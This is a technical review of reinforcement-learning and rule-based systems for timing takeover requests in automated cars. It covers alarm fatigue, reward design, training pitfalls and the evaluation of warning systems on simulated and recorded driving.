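Pre-alerts may also affect how drivers behave before any alert sounds. While the car was driving itself and no pre-alert had yet begun, drivers with a phone task looked at the road 9 per cent of the time in the condition without pre-alerts, compared with 4 or 5 per cent in the two conditions with them. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that drivers checked the road less often when they could count on a pre-alert. Such reliance would make a hazard more dangerous if no pre-alert came.

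Every pre-alert in the experiment led to a handover. In the roadworks example, 70 of 100 pre-alerts would not, so drivers may learn to ignore them. Participants were evenly split on which of the two sounds they preferred, but they more often rated the quickening beeps, the more promising sound, as highly annoying. Twenty seconds of these beeps for roadworks on the shoulder would probably be worse than a short chime. A designer should give pre-alerts their own penalty and model how drivers respond after many needless ones.

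### Why a fixed penalty misses alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the slower, weaker or absent response of people who have heard many false alarms. For a simple illustration with invented numbers, suppose a new driver responds to every request, and each false alarm multiplies the chance of a response by 0.995. After n false alarms, the share of hazards that get both a request and a response is

detection rate × 0.995ⁿ

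| Hazards detected | False alarms so far | Chance that the driver responds | Hazards with a request and a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 95% | 94% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 95% | 86% |

If the more sensitive detector gives 100 false alarms in the time that the other gives 10, it detects more hazards but gets fewer responses from drivers. It would get more responses than the other only if it gave fewer than about 29 false alarms in that time.

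Each false alarm in this example has too small an effect on drivers' responses for a short experiment to detect. Four false alarms, the number in Ayoub and colleagues' study, would reduce the chance of a response by 2 per cent, and the 12 in Lees and Lee's study by 6 per cent. A study could therefore find no significant effect even if its drivers would ignore four in ten takeover requests after 100 false alarms.

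A fixed warning penalty, c, cannot represent this loss. In the earlier example, a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 and a response lowers the chance of a crash by 0.7. For a new driver and a detector that catches 99 per cent of hazards, one false alarm then adds about 3.5 to the expected penalty at the next hazard (0.99 × 0.005 × 0.7 × 1,000). If the driver will meet ten more hazards and his response never recovers, the total is about 35. For a driver whose chance of responding has already fallen to 60 per cent, the total is only 21, because the false alarm lowers that chance by a smaller amount. The right penalty therefore depends on the driver's history and on how long he will keep using the car.

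With c at 1, the agent's penalty would leave out nearly all of this loss. Raising c to 35 would also be wrong, because it would penalise the agent just as much for justified warnings, which probably make drivers more willing to respond. The driver model should therefore represent the loss as a higher h₁. When the chance of a response falls from 100 to 60 per cent, h₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.48.

Even a simulator with the right driver model can fail to teach the agent about fatigue. If each episode ends once the car has passed the roadworks, and the next begins with a fresh driver, the agent's training never includes the later effects of its false alarms. Longer episodes alone won't fix this, because discounting shrinks the penalties for later crashes. At ten decisions a second, even a discount factor of 0.9999 per decision reduces the penalty for a crash an hour later to less than 3 per cent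 of its full value.

One solution is to keep episodes short, carry the driver's condition over from each episode to the next, and add a penalty at the end of each episode for any damage done. In the example, this final penalty would be about 35 for giving a new driver one false alarm and zero for giving a justified warning. The designer can estimate the penalty from a separate simulation of many trips.

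### Putting warning history into the state

The agent's state also has to distinguish fresh drivers from fatigued ones. In the simple example, the number of false alarms is enough, because it determines the chance of a response. A more realistic model would also let justified requests restore some of the driver's willingness to respond. If R is the chance of a response, the update could be

after a false alarm: R ← 0.995R

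after a justified request: R ← R + 0.2(1 − R)

The 0.2 is also invented. One justified request would raise R from 0.60 to 0.68. If we leave out missed hazards, a driver who hears 10 false alarms per hazard would eventually have about an 80 per cent chance of responding to a hazard. The chance would be about 50 per cent with 36 false alarms per hazard and only 4 per cent with 360. Merging repeated alarms could therefore improve safety considerably, even though it gives the car no new information about the road.

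In practice, R changes depending on whether the driver believes a request was justified, and once he has taken over he often can't check whether it was. The state should therefore record whether each recent request had a cause the driver could see, along with the number of recent requests and how he responded to them. But if the simulated driver becomes more responsive after any request with a visible cause, the agent may learn to request takeovers at harmless roadworks to build his trust. The designer can check for this by counting requests in situations that the car would have handled safely.

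The car can't observe R directly, but it can maintain a belief about it, as it does for attention. Suppose every driver is either responsive or fatigued, and that 95 per cent of responsive drivers look up within 2 seconds of a chime, compared with 50 per cent of fatigued drivers. If the car initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to its driver being fatigued, and the driver fails to look up in time, that probability rises to 0.15/0.185, or 0.81. The agent could then send the next request earlier, use a louder sound or start slowing the car at the same time. A slow response may also mean that the driver was absorbed in a book, so the agent needs to track attention and fatigue separately.

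Trust is a less direct measure than the driver's response. Feng points out that a person can distrust the automation and still be able to intervene, or trust it and be unable to resume control. In the 2021 experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, 42 people watched videos of an automated car that handled 95, 80 or 70 per cent of situations successfully. Their trust ratings quickly followed the car's performance, but their takeover decisions still depended on whether the first ten videos had shown only successes or only failures. The failures were driving errors, not false alarms, but the result suggests that a model based only on trust ratings would miss some of the effect of experience on behaviour.

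Measuring drivers' bodily responses is not yet a good substitute for asking them how much they trust the car. In their 2022 study, Ayoub and colleagues used heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements to predict whether drivers would rate their trust at 5 or more out of 10. Their model's F1 score, which combines the share of its trust predictions that were right with the share of trusting ratings it identified, was 89.1 per cent. A program that always predicted trust would have scored 87.8 per cent, because 78 per cent of the ratings were at least 5. When the researchers used equal numbers of high and low ratings, the model was right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also left the false-alarm group out of the model, so the study doesn't show whether it can detect distrust caused by false alarms.

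The biggest unknown is how quickly fatigue develops. If each false alarm multiplied the chance of a response by 0.999 instead of 0.995, a driver would respond to 90 per cent of requests after 100 false alarms. With a factor of 0.98, the driver would respond to only 13 per cent. Feng calls for studies that follow drivers through repeated use, which could narrow this range. Until then, a designer can train the agent with drivers who develop alarm fatigue at different rates and check whether its policy still works for those who develop it fastest.

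## Training the agent and comparing it with fixed rules

Once a designer has set the penalties and built the simulated drivers, training repeats one short cycle, often millions of times.

### The training cycle

The simulator starts each drive by randomly choosing whether the roadworks block the lane, what the cameras will report, and what kind of driver is in the car. At each decision, the agent waits or sends a request. The simulator then advances the drive by half a second, during which the driver may look up, take the wheel or carry on reading. The agent receives its reward and a new observation, and the program adjusts its estimate of how good that action was. When the car has passed the roadworks, stopped or crashed, the simulator starts another drive.

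Q-learning is a simple way to make the adjustment. It keeps a table of values, one for each action in each state, and changes one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

As before, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the value in the Bellman equation, calculated from the one outcome that occurred instead of an average over possible outcomes. Suppose the table's estimate for waiting at 210 metres is −100. The agent waits, receives a reward of 0 and reaches 195 metres, where the better action has a value of −200. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, the new estimate is −100 + 0.1 × (−198 + 100), or −109.8.

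The agent also has to try actions that look worse, in case its estimates are wrong. Usually it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. *Hierarchical Clustering-Based State Grouping Reinforcement Learning for Switching Decision of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ouyang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) starts ε at 0.5 and reduces it to 0.02. With ε at 0.5, an agent that can only wait or send a request would send one by chance at one decision in four. There are 26 decisions between the sign and the 210-metre point, so the agent would get that far without sending a request only about once in 1,800 approaches, even if it preferred to wait. It would learn almost nothing about late requests until ε had fallen. A designer can avoid this by choosing a random moment for the request once per drive.

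A table works only if the states are few enough to list. A deep Q-network instead uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the observation, so what the agent learns at 210 metres also changes its estimates at 205 metres. This makes training less stable, because each update changes many values at once, including the targets for later updates. To reduce this instability, the program stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It also calculates the target values with an older copy of the network that changes more slowly.

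### Why rare hazards slow learning

In the table version, a crash at first changes only the value of the last decision before it. The next crash can move some of the penalty one decision further back. The last useful moment for a request is 12 decisions before the crash, so the agent needs at least 12 crashes before its estimate for waiting at that moment changes. A replay buffer that contains a crash speeds this up by reusing it many times.

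At one decision a second, a buffer of 100,000 steps, the size that Ouyang and colleagues use, holds about 28 hours of driving. With one hazard per 100 hours, as in the earlier example, it would contain no hazard roughly three-quarters of the time.

Designers therefore make hazards more common in the simulator, which distorts what the agent learns. In the earlier example, with hazards in 40 per cent of simulated approaches and 5 per cent of real ones, an agent meant to have a warning threshold of 10 per cent would in effect warn at a real probability of about 0.9 per cent. The conversion is

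real odds = simulated odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

where π is the real share of approaches with a hazard and q is the simulated share.

To correct this during training, the program can multiply every update from a hazard drive by π/q and every update from an ordinary drive by (1 − π)/(1 − q). In the example, these weights are 0.125 and 1.58. The agent still learns from many different hazards, but each one has less effect on training. Some programs also pick surprising steps from the replay buffer more often. Because crashes are surprising, they get picked more often too, which needs a separate correction.

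### A decision tree that beat two networks

Mediator, an EU-funded project, aimed to develop a system that continually assesses whether the driver or the automation is fitter to drive. Several students at Delft trained agents for its decision module. Bakos's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation* (2021), dealt with automation that fails or reaches the limit of its domain. The simulated car had only manual driving and Level 4, so it was not conditionally automated. But one of the agent's six actions was to suggest that the driver take over and prepare them to do so, which is close to a takeover request.

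The agent observed how many steps the driver needed to get ready (5 or 10, depending on how absorbing their activity was) and exactly how long the automation would stay within its domain. Only sudden failures were unpredictable, and half of all episodes contained one. The simulated driver accepted a suggestion 80 per cent of the time, rejected it 10 per cent of the time and otherwise didn't respond. If whoever was in control was unfit to drive, the chance of an accident was 10 per cent at each step. Over ten such steps, the chance of an accident is 65 per cent, though Bakos thought one was almost certain.

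Bakos's first reward function penalised accidents and time at higher risk, and rewarded low-risk driving and reaching the end of the episode. With these rewards, the agent didn't learn to get the driver's approval and took many unnecessary actions. He added rewards and penalties for particular actions in particular situations, and ran more than 200 training experiments with different settings. He then ran two deep Q-networks and a hand-written decision tree for 5,000 episodes each.

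| Policy | Ended in an accident | Reached the end | Unnecessary actions | Handovers to the driver that had approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Basic network | 17.9% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 22% |
| Network with extensions | 2.6% | 0.08% | 4.8% | 58% |

The better network had twice as many accidents as the tree, and even this comparison makes it look better than it was, because its frequent emergency stops left it less time to crash. It reached the end in only 4 of 5,000 episodes, so it must have made an emergency stop in about 97 per cent of them. By Bakos's criteria, 57 per cent of its stops were correct.

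The tree's perfect scores in the two right-hand columns were guaranteed, because its rules exclude any action that Bakos counts as unnecessary and any handover enforced without approval. Accidents are a more independent test, and the tree also performed better on that measure.

The tree collected more reward than either network, so training failed to find a better policy that was available under the reward Bakos had written. This weakens his conclusion that a deep Q-network could not learn a suitable policy from a reward based on intuition. He acknowledges the problem in his discussion and suggests that the algorithm or the training setup may be at fault. The complicated reward may still have contributed, because some of it depended on combinations of events that the agent rarely encountered.

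Other Delft agents outperformed their trees, but on tasks less like takeover requests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Switching of Semiautomated Vehicles Under Uncomfortable Driving Situations*, Ceren Ugurlu trained agents to change the level of automation when a driver was uncomfortable, for example in a traffic jam. Her deep Q-network resolved 92 per cent of the situations, and the tree resolved 68 per cent. But both made unsafe changes in about 33 per cent of their actions, such as giving control to a driver who wasn't ready. She set the discount factor to 0.1 because higher values gave lower rewards. At 0.1, a penalty two steps away counts for 1 per cent of its size, so training did little to discourage changes that would cause trouble later.

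A third algorithm, A2C, made unsafe changes in only 22 per cent of its actions in that study. But A2C performed worst of the three algorithms tested in Irem Ugurlu's *Reinforcement learning for switching control of semi-automated vehicles with driver fatigue*, where the agent offers automation to a sleepy driver. So an algorithm's success on one switching problem is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

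### Higher rewards without a count of crashes

Ouyang and colleagues also used the Mediator simulator, to study what to do when a driver becomes distracted. Their agent can remind the driver to pay attention, suggest or enforce a change of automation level, make an emergency stop or do nothing. They first trained one deep Q-network on all states. Then, to improve training in states that rarely occur, they grouped the states by automation level and by how distracted the driver was, and trained a separate sub-agent for each group, starting its episodes in that group. They kept the thirteen sub-agents that earned more reward in their groups than the existing policy, and a master policy chooses which of them acts in each state.

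The researchers compared this system with the single network and with a tree of hand-written rules over 1,000 episodes at each road length.

| | 5 km | 10 km | 20 km | 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, rule tree | 4.10 | 3.22 | 2.61 | 1.72 |
| Average reward, single network | 4.74 | 3.95 | 3.43 | 2.57 |
| Average reward, grouped agents | 4.78 | 4.19 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| Trips completed, rule tree | 93% | 80% | 65% | 51% |
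| Trips completed, grouped agents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The single network accounts for most of the improvement over the tree, with 94 per cent of the gain on the shortest road and 69 per cent on the longest. Ouyang and colleagues report a 72 per cent improvement for the grouped agents on the longest road, but that figure depends on the reward's zero point. Adding 10 points to every trip's reward would leave each policy's behaviour unchanged but reduce the improvement to 11 per cent.

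The study measured how long the driver was unfit, but it didn't measure crashes. On the 30-kilometre road, the driver was unfit for an average of 342 seconds with the grouped agents and 276 with the tree. The tree's trips were often shorter because it stopped the car, and as a share of driving time, the driver was unfit slightly less with the grouped agents (26 per cent) than with the tree (28 per cent). But stopping is sometimes the right response to an unfit driver. In one example, the tree made an emergency stop when a driver who was already unfit became distracted. The grouped agents had switched the car to Level 2 earlier, so they reminded the driver and kept going. Continuing may have been more dangerous, because Level 2 relies on the driver to watch the road.

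A policy can earn a higher average reward and still crash more often. Suppose a completed trip earns 5 points, an early stop earns nothing, and a crash loses 100. Over 1,000 trips, a cautious policy crashes once and stops early 70 times, for an average of 4.55 points per trip. A bolder policy never stops early and crashes three times, for an average of 4.69. Whether the extra crashes are an acceptable exchange for more completed trips depends on the penalties, and the average reward alone doesn't show that this exchange took place.

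### Alert or no alert

DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*, trained an agent that can only send an alert or stay silent. The simulated drivers drive manually and merge on a motorway, so the alerts are not takeover requests, but the agent's decision is similar. A distracted driver keeps repeating their last action, and an accepted alert makes them more likely to become or stay attentive for a while.

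The agent gains 10 points for each step in which it stays silent after the driver was attentive, and loses 10 for each step in which the driver is distracted. If it alerts a distracted driver who then becomes attentive, it gains 30. It loses 5 points for a collision. It also earns rewards for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane.

Under this reward, the agent forfeits 10 points for a needless alert, twice the penalty for a collision, although it may also lose later rewards if the collision ends the run. The agent also earns more when a driver lapses and recovers than when the driver stays attentive. Over two steps, it earns 20 points if the driver stays attentive without an alert, but 30 if the driver becomes distracted and recovers after an alert (10 for the silence, minus 10 for the distraction, plus 30 for the recovery). A designer who copied this reward for takeover requests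 would give the agent a reason to let drivers become distracted.

DeCastro and colleagues named their four driver types after characters from *The Simpsons*. The table shows each type's average distraction penalty with an alert policy trained for that type, a policy trained for an average driver, and no alerts.

| Driver | Chance of becoming distracted, per step | Most an alert changes that chance | Own policy | Average policy | No alerts |
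|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 0.2 | 0.01 | −85 | −181 | −192 |
| Marge | 0.2 | 0.2 | −80 | −45 | −176 |
| Bart | 0.8 | 0.01 | −123 | −744 | −745 |
| Homer | 0.8 | 0.8 | −117 | −162 | −770 |

Across the four driver types, the personal policies averaged −101, the average policy −283 and no alerts −471. These averages are less convincing evidence for adapting alerts to the driver than they appear, because Bart's result is hard to believe. Without alerts, he is distracted 80 per cent of the time. Under the model's own probabilities, accepting every alert would reduce that only to 79 per cent, which fits his tiny improvement under the average policy but can't explain the change from −745 to −123 under his personal policy. Lisa's result has the same problem. Something other than the alerts must have differed between those runs, and DeCastro and colleagues don't identify it.

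The results for Marge and Homer, who respond readily to alerts, are more plausible, but they give only mixed support for personal policies. The average policy kept Marge more attentive than her own did, with some loss of speed. The paper gives no collision rates or counts of needless alerts for any policy.

A personal policy also requires the car to know what kind of driver it has. The researchers tried to infer this from recorded driving. Without labels, the types overlapped heavily. With labels for 20 per cent of the data, the easily distracted types separated well. The Lisa and Marge types remained harder to tell apart, although only one of them responds to alerts.

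In an online survey, 500 people watched example runs of the driver model and rated how safe, distracted or risky the driving looked. Their ratings broadly matched what the researchers had intended. This gives some support to the driver model, but the survey provides no evidence about the alert policy because no participant received an alert.

### Spreading requests across traffic

Timing that works for one car's takeover request may work badly when every car uses it. Alms, Noulis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Control*, simulated a two-lane motorway leading into a zone where automated driving is forbidden. In their model, a car leaves a larger gap to the vehicle ahead while its driver prepares to take over, and the driver may drive less well for a while afterward. When every car in heavy traffic hands over just before the zone, the combined slowing causes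 a jam, and average travel times can rise sixfold.

Their roadside agent divides the approach into 14 cells and, once a second, sets the probability of sending a request to the automated cars in each cell. Every automated car must receive a request before the zone, so there are no false alarms and the agent decides only when and where to send each request. The reward for a request increases with distance along the road, up to 10 points, but a request sent in the last cells incurs a 100-point penalty. A high average speed also increases the reward.

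Alms and colleagues trained two versions of the agent on heavy traffic in which 80 per cent of vehicles had some automation, then tested them on lighter traffic and other mixes as well. Both prevented the jams, as did a hand-written rule from the European project TransAID. That rule groups cars into virtual platoons and schedules their takeover requests one after another. Its travel times were about as good as the agents', but in heavy traffic it ended automated driving earlier. In the lightest traffic, the agents lost their advantage, and spreading the requests at random worked well. A learned policy was therefore most useful in the conditions it had trained on, where the simpler methods did less well.

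An earlier version of the reward penalized each request strongly, with smaller penalties further along the road. Alms and colleagues expected the agent to delay its requests. Instead it sent all of them in the first cell. This slowed the traffic at the entrance, so fewer cars got in and the agent was penalized for fewer requests. A designer simulating a single car might not see this failure, because there would be no traffic behind the car to slow down. The study mainly measured travel time and distance in automated mode, so it doesn't show whether spreading the requests prevents crashes.

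### What a fair comparison needs

All of these agents interacted with simulated drivers. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which a trained agent decided when to send takeover requests to human participants.

Recent experiments with people have tested takeover requests that adapt without a learning agent. Umpaipant (2024), in *Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver's Cognitive State for Take-over Request*, adjusted the strength of the alert to the driver's state in a driving simulator, and reports responses about 1.75 seconds faster on average than with static alerts. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, varied the time budget and the position of the display. They propose, for example, longer budgets and head-up displays for harmless events in complex surroundings. A designer could write either idea as a few lines of code, so a learned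 policy is worth training only if it outperforms rules like these.

A comparison should start by giving the agent and the rule the same information. If the agent knows where the driver is looking and the rule knows only the distance, a win for the agent may show nothing more than the value of a camera. The rule also needs tuning. Ouyang and colleagues set their tree's rules from practical experience, while their agents trained on the very reward that decided the comparison. A reasonable rule for takeover requests would be

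send when time left ≤ predicted takeover time + buffer, and belief in a hazard > threshold

The first condition is the adaptive time budget that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* favours over a fixed one. The rule has only two numbers to tune, the buffer and the threshold. Trying 20 values of each gives 400 combinations, which can all be run on the agent's training drives before both policies are tested on new drives.

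Training involves chance, so the designer should repeat it with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Suppose five trainings of the same agent give 4, 5, 5, 6 and 30 crashes per 1,000 hazards. The best result is 4 and the average is 10. A designer who trained only once could have got the 30. Alms and colleagues ran 10 simulations for every traffic condition, but these varied the traffic, not the training. The 5,000 episodes in Bakos's tests likewise measure each trained network precisely but do not show how another training run would have turned out.

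Crashes and false alarms should be reported in separate columns, because a single score can hide a worse result on either. Suppose the agent has 2 crashes per 1,000 hazards and 40 false alarms per 100 hours, while the rule has 4 crashes and 10 false alarms. The designer can lower the rule's threshold until it also gives 40 false alarms per 100 hours, then compare the crash rates. Distinguishing 2 crashes per 1,000 hazards from 4 with a comfortable margin takes tens of thousands of simulated hazards. These can all come from drives with hazards, while false alarms are counted on ordinary drives. Emergency stops should also have a column, because otherwise a policy like Bakos's better network will look safer than it is.

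The test should also include noisy observations. Bakos expected noise to make his tree fail badly and thought a well-trained network could cope, at least in theory, but he tested neither prediction. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes cameras that track a driver's attention as sensitive to poor lighting and to anything that blocks their view, so a real car would have such noise. If a learned policy has an advantage over a tuned rule, it may well appear under these conditions, but the rule should be tuned on the same noisy observations the agent is trained on.

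## Testing warnings on recorded driving

Recorded driving contains the glare, odd traffic and sensor faults that simulators tend to leave out. To test a warning system on a recording, a researcher replays the drive, has the system use what the car had observed so far to decide at each step whether to warn, and compares its warnings with what happened next.

Two of the three tests on recorded driving below evaluate programs that predict when drivers will take over from Level 2 systems, and the third evaluates a dashcam alert system that learned from labelled examples. None involves an agent trained to send takeover requests. Researchers at the University of South Florida led all three, so the results are not fully independent.

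### Four measures and a ranking score

In an invented example, 200 hours of recordings contain 40 hazards, and a system gives 130 warnings, 30 of them for hazards. The other 100 are false alarms, or 0.5 per driving hour. The system detects 75 per cent of the hazards. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were justified, is 23 per cent. If only 18 of the 30 justified warnings had a lead time of at least 6 seconds, a driver who is reading would have enough time to take over in 45 per cent of the hazards.

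A lower threshold would detect more hazards and cause more false alarms, so the share detected means little without the false-alarm rate. A useful test report gives the share of hazards detected early enough at a fixed number of false alarms per hour.

Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, point out that a correct prediction can come too late to be useful. But a long average lead time can also be a bad sign, because a system that raises the alarm at random will often do so long before a crash. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, tested several collision predictors on 1,344 dashcam clips, half of which contained a collision or near miss. An older predictor called DSTA had an average lead time of 9.8 seconds, twice that of their own BADAS-Open, yet it could barely distinguish dangerous clips from ordinary ones.

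Precision depends on how common hazards are. Half the clips in that test were dangerous, so a system that flagged every clip would have had a precision of 50 per cent. Hazards are rare on the road, so the base-rate calculation gives a far lower precision for the same detector there.

Many papers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a car needs a threshold to decide when to warn.

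Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false alarm rate. In an invented example, detectors A and B each score every second of driving. Detector A scores 90 per cent of dangerous seconds above every ordinary second, and the rest above half of the ordinary seconds. Detector B scores every dangerous second above 95 per cent of ordinary seconds and below the other 5 per cent. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At one false alarm an hour, A detects about 90 per cent of dangerous seconds, while B detects none because 180 ordinary seconds in every hour score higher than any dangerous one.

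### Predicting takeovers in everyday driving

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 205 hours of everyday driving from 173 drivers, with video of the road and the driver alongside data from the car. Their benchmark uses 162 of those hours, which contain 1,793 takeovers. Every half second, a model receives the last 5 seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next 3. The researchers tested the models on drivers whose data they had not used for training.

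At one false alarm per hour, the best model detected 28 per cent of takeovers. Allowing two false alarms per hour raised this to only 30 per cent. The median earliest warning came 3.0 seconds before the takeover, which is too late for a driver who needs 6 seconds. The test could not record a longer lead time because the models predict only 3 seconds ahead.

Even this result overstates how well the model anticipates takeovers, because the model's inputs included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. A driver who brakes is often already taking over, and a request at that point is useless. The researchers also ran a harder test that hid these inputs and ended each 5-second window at least a second before the driver's first action. In that test, the best model detected 2 of 92 takeovers at one false alarm per hour.

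The models' average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, shows a similar pattern. Guessing would score about the share of windows that precede a takeover. When given the driver's inputs, one model scored 0.478, compared with 0.120 for guessing. In the harder test it scored 0.056, compared with 0.035 for guessing. Wang and colleagues also tried recordings of up to a minute, video features and other training methods, but no score exceeded 0.070. They conclude that the recorded signals contain little information about a takeover before it begins, and suggest that better measurements of the driver, such as gaze or bodily responses, might help.

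Performance also varied widely by type of takeover. With the driver's inputs visible, average precision per takeover was 0.72 when only the steering assistance switched off, but 0.05 when steering and speed control switched off together. A model can therefore score well overall while missing most cases in which the driver has to take back both steering and speed control at once.

The BATON team also compared their models with a predictor already in use. openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people can add to their cars, continually estimates the probability that it will disengage. On the test drives for which those estimates were available, openpilot's predictor had an average precision of 0.293, compared with 0.771 for the simplest of the team's tree-based models and 0.122 for guessing.

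The gap is large, but it comes from only five drives with 30 takeovers. The tree-based model scored much higher on those drives than on the full test set, where it scored 0.479, so they may have been unusually easy for it. It also had access to the driver's inputs. Only three takeovers remained in the harder test, too few to show which predictor is better at anticipating a driver who hasn't yet acted.

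### One system with two false-alarm rates

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers a narrower situation, in which a car with driver assistance switched on closes in on the vehicle ahead. It examines whether drivers are more likely to take over when the car brakes less than a person would.

Researchers fitted a braking formula to what drivers did after taking over. For each moment before a takeover, they ran the formula for one second from the car's actual speed and position and compared the resulting looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, with that of the actual car. If a car closes a 30-metre gap at 6 metres a second, looming is 0.20 per second. If the formula would have reduced the closing speed to 5.7 metres a second at the same gap, looming would be 0.19, so the car has an excess of 0.01. Each additional 0.01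 of excess raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20 per cent.

Adding excess looming to a prediction model raised its AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. To turn the model into an alarm, Wang and Zhou chose thresholds on one set of drivers and tested them on others. The test had 308 disengagements and 1,268 comparison windows of up to 3 seconds, in which the car was closing on another vehicle but the assistance stayed on.

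| Target for false alarms | Comparison windows with a false alarm | Disengagements detected | Detected at least 1 s early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.765, at the 2 per cent target the alarm misses two-thirds of disengagements and gives a full second's notice of only one in five. The lead times may also overstate how early the alarm warns the driver, because they run until the assistance switches off. In about two-thirds of takeovers with braking or steering in the wider dataset, the driver had started to act before then, usually by a fraction of a second.

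Wang and Zhou also set a threshold based on the share of quarter-second prediction intervals with a false alarm, instead of the share of whole windows. With a 5 per cent target for intervals, the alarm detected 57.1 per cent of disengagements. It went off wrongly in 5.3 per cent of intervals and 10.0 per cent of windows. The window figure is higher because a false alarm in one interval counts against the whole window.

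The same alarm at the same threshold therefore looks almost twice as good when the tester counts intervals rather than windows. This explains most of the difference between the 57.1 per cent detected by intervals and the 48.0 per cent in the table, both with a false-alarm figure of 5.3 per cent, so the higher figure is a poor reason to prefer the first alarm. Judged by windows, that alarm performs about as well as the one in the table's last row.

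The gap between the two counts would be much wider if errors were independent. Windows contained about nine intervals on average, so independent errors at a rate of 5.3 per cent per interval would put at least one error in about 39 per cent of windows. The actual figure was 10.0 per cent, so false alarms tend to come in runs.

Neither figure gives false alarms per driving hour, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge. That rate also depends on how often a car closes in on another vehicle. If it does so 20 times an hour, false alarms in 2.3 per cent of windows amount to about one every two hours. At 200 times an hour, there would be nearly five an hour. Measuring the actual frequency requires continuous recordings, but the researchers had selected short comparison windows from longer drives.

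### A system that can wait for more evidence

*Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) introduces VLAlert, a system that monitors dashcam video and warns the driver of danger. Once a second, it selects whether to stay silent, observe or alert. The driver hears nothing when it observes, unlike with a pre-alert.

VLAlert always receives eight video frames, and its previous choice determines which ones. After it stays silent, the frames are spread over a long period to show the general situation. After it chooses to observe, they cover a medium period at two different spacings. After an alert, they are recent and close together, which makes fast movement easier to detect. Choosing to observe therefore changes the evidence for the next decision as well as delaying the warning.

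VLAlert uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to describe the danger in each frame. Smaller networks use the model's internal representation of those descriptions to estimate the danger and choose an action. Fixed rules then filter these choices. VLAlert can go straight from silence to an alert only if it gives alerting a probability above 0.6, and the driver hears a warning only after two alert decisions in a row. Requiring two in a row suppresses brief errors but gives the driver one second less warning.

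VLAlert looks much like the agent described in earlier sections, but it was trained without a reward. The researchers labelled every second of their training videos with an action, and VLAlert learned to choose that action. They labelled the last 5 seconds before an accident or other dangerous event "alert", any earlier seconds in which the danger was already visible "observe", and the rest "silent". In the last stage of training, VLAlert's own previous choices determined which frames it received, but it was still learning to match the labels.

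The researchers therefore did not have to set a warning penalty or a crash penalty. They decided when warnings should come by writing the 5-second rule, and the training treats an alert on an empty road and an alert 6 seconds before a crash as the same kind of error. A reinforcement-learning agent would have to learn when to warn from the consequences.

Five seconds before impact is also early compared with when skilled drivers react. Goldshmidt and colleagues asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates to mark when they would react in videos of 726 collisions. The median reaction came 1.70 seconds before impact, and only about 5 per cent came more than 3.47 seconds before. Much of the footage labelled "alert" may therefore show nothing a skilled driver would react to. This is also a problem for takeover requests, because a driver who is reading needs the warning much earlier than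 1.70 seconds before impact.

The evidence that observing helps is modest. Only about 5 per cent of the training decisions had the "observe" label, and 95 per cent of those came from one dataset. Merging "observe" with "alert" lowered AUROC from 0.734 to 0.726, and merging it with "silent" lowered it to 0.705. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed either way.

### How VLAlert compares with Open-BADAS

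The main test used 1,219 videos, of which 794 contained a dangerous event. Open-BADAS, a version of the BADAS-Open predictor, came closest to VLAlert overall.

| | VLAlert | Open-BADAS |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| Dangerous videos with an alert | 88.4% | 88.2% |
| Precision of each one-second decision | 0.188 | 0.184 |
| DAUS | 0.4878 | 0.4752 |

A precision of 0.188 means that 81 of every 100 seconds VLAlert flagged were outside the labelled alert period. Its other published scores imply that about 12 per cent of all seconds had the "alert" label and that VLAlert flagged about 41 per cent of the other seconds. At that rate, it would flag about 25 minutes of every hour of ordinary driving. The true figure may well be lower, because many of the test's supposedly safe seconds come from videos that end in an accident. The rule requiring two alert decisions in a row would also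 remove some false alarms. The paper does not report the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

DAUS, or Driver-Aware Utility Score, is the researchers' attempt to combine the important measures in one number:

DAUS = (M × V × P × U)^(1/4)

The formula multiplies four parts, M, V, P and U, so a system that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. M is a ranking score that doesn't depend on the threshold, V is the share of dangerous videos with an alert, and P is the precision of each decision. U is the average lead time divided by a target lead time, capped at 1.

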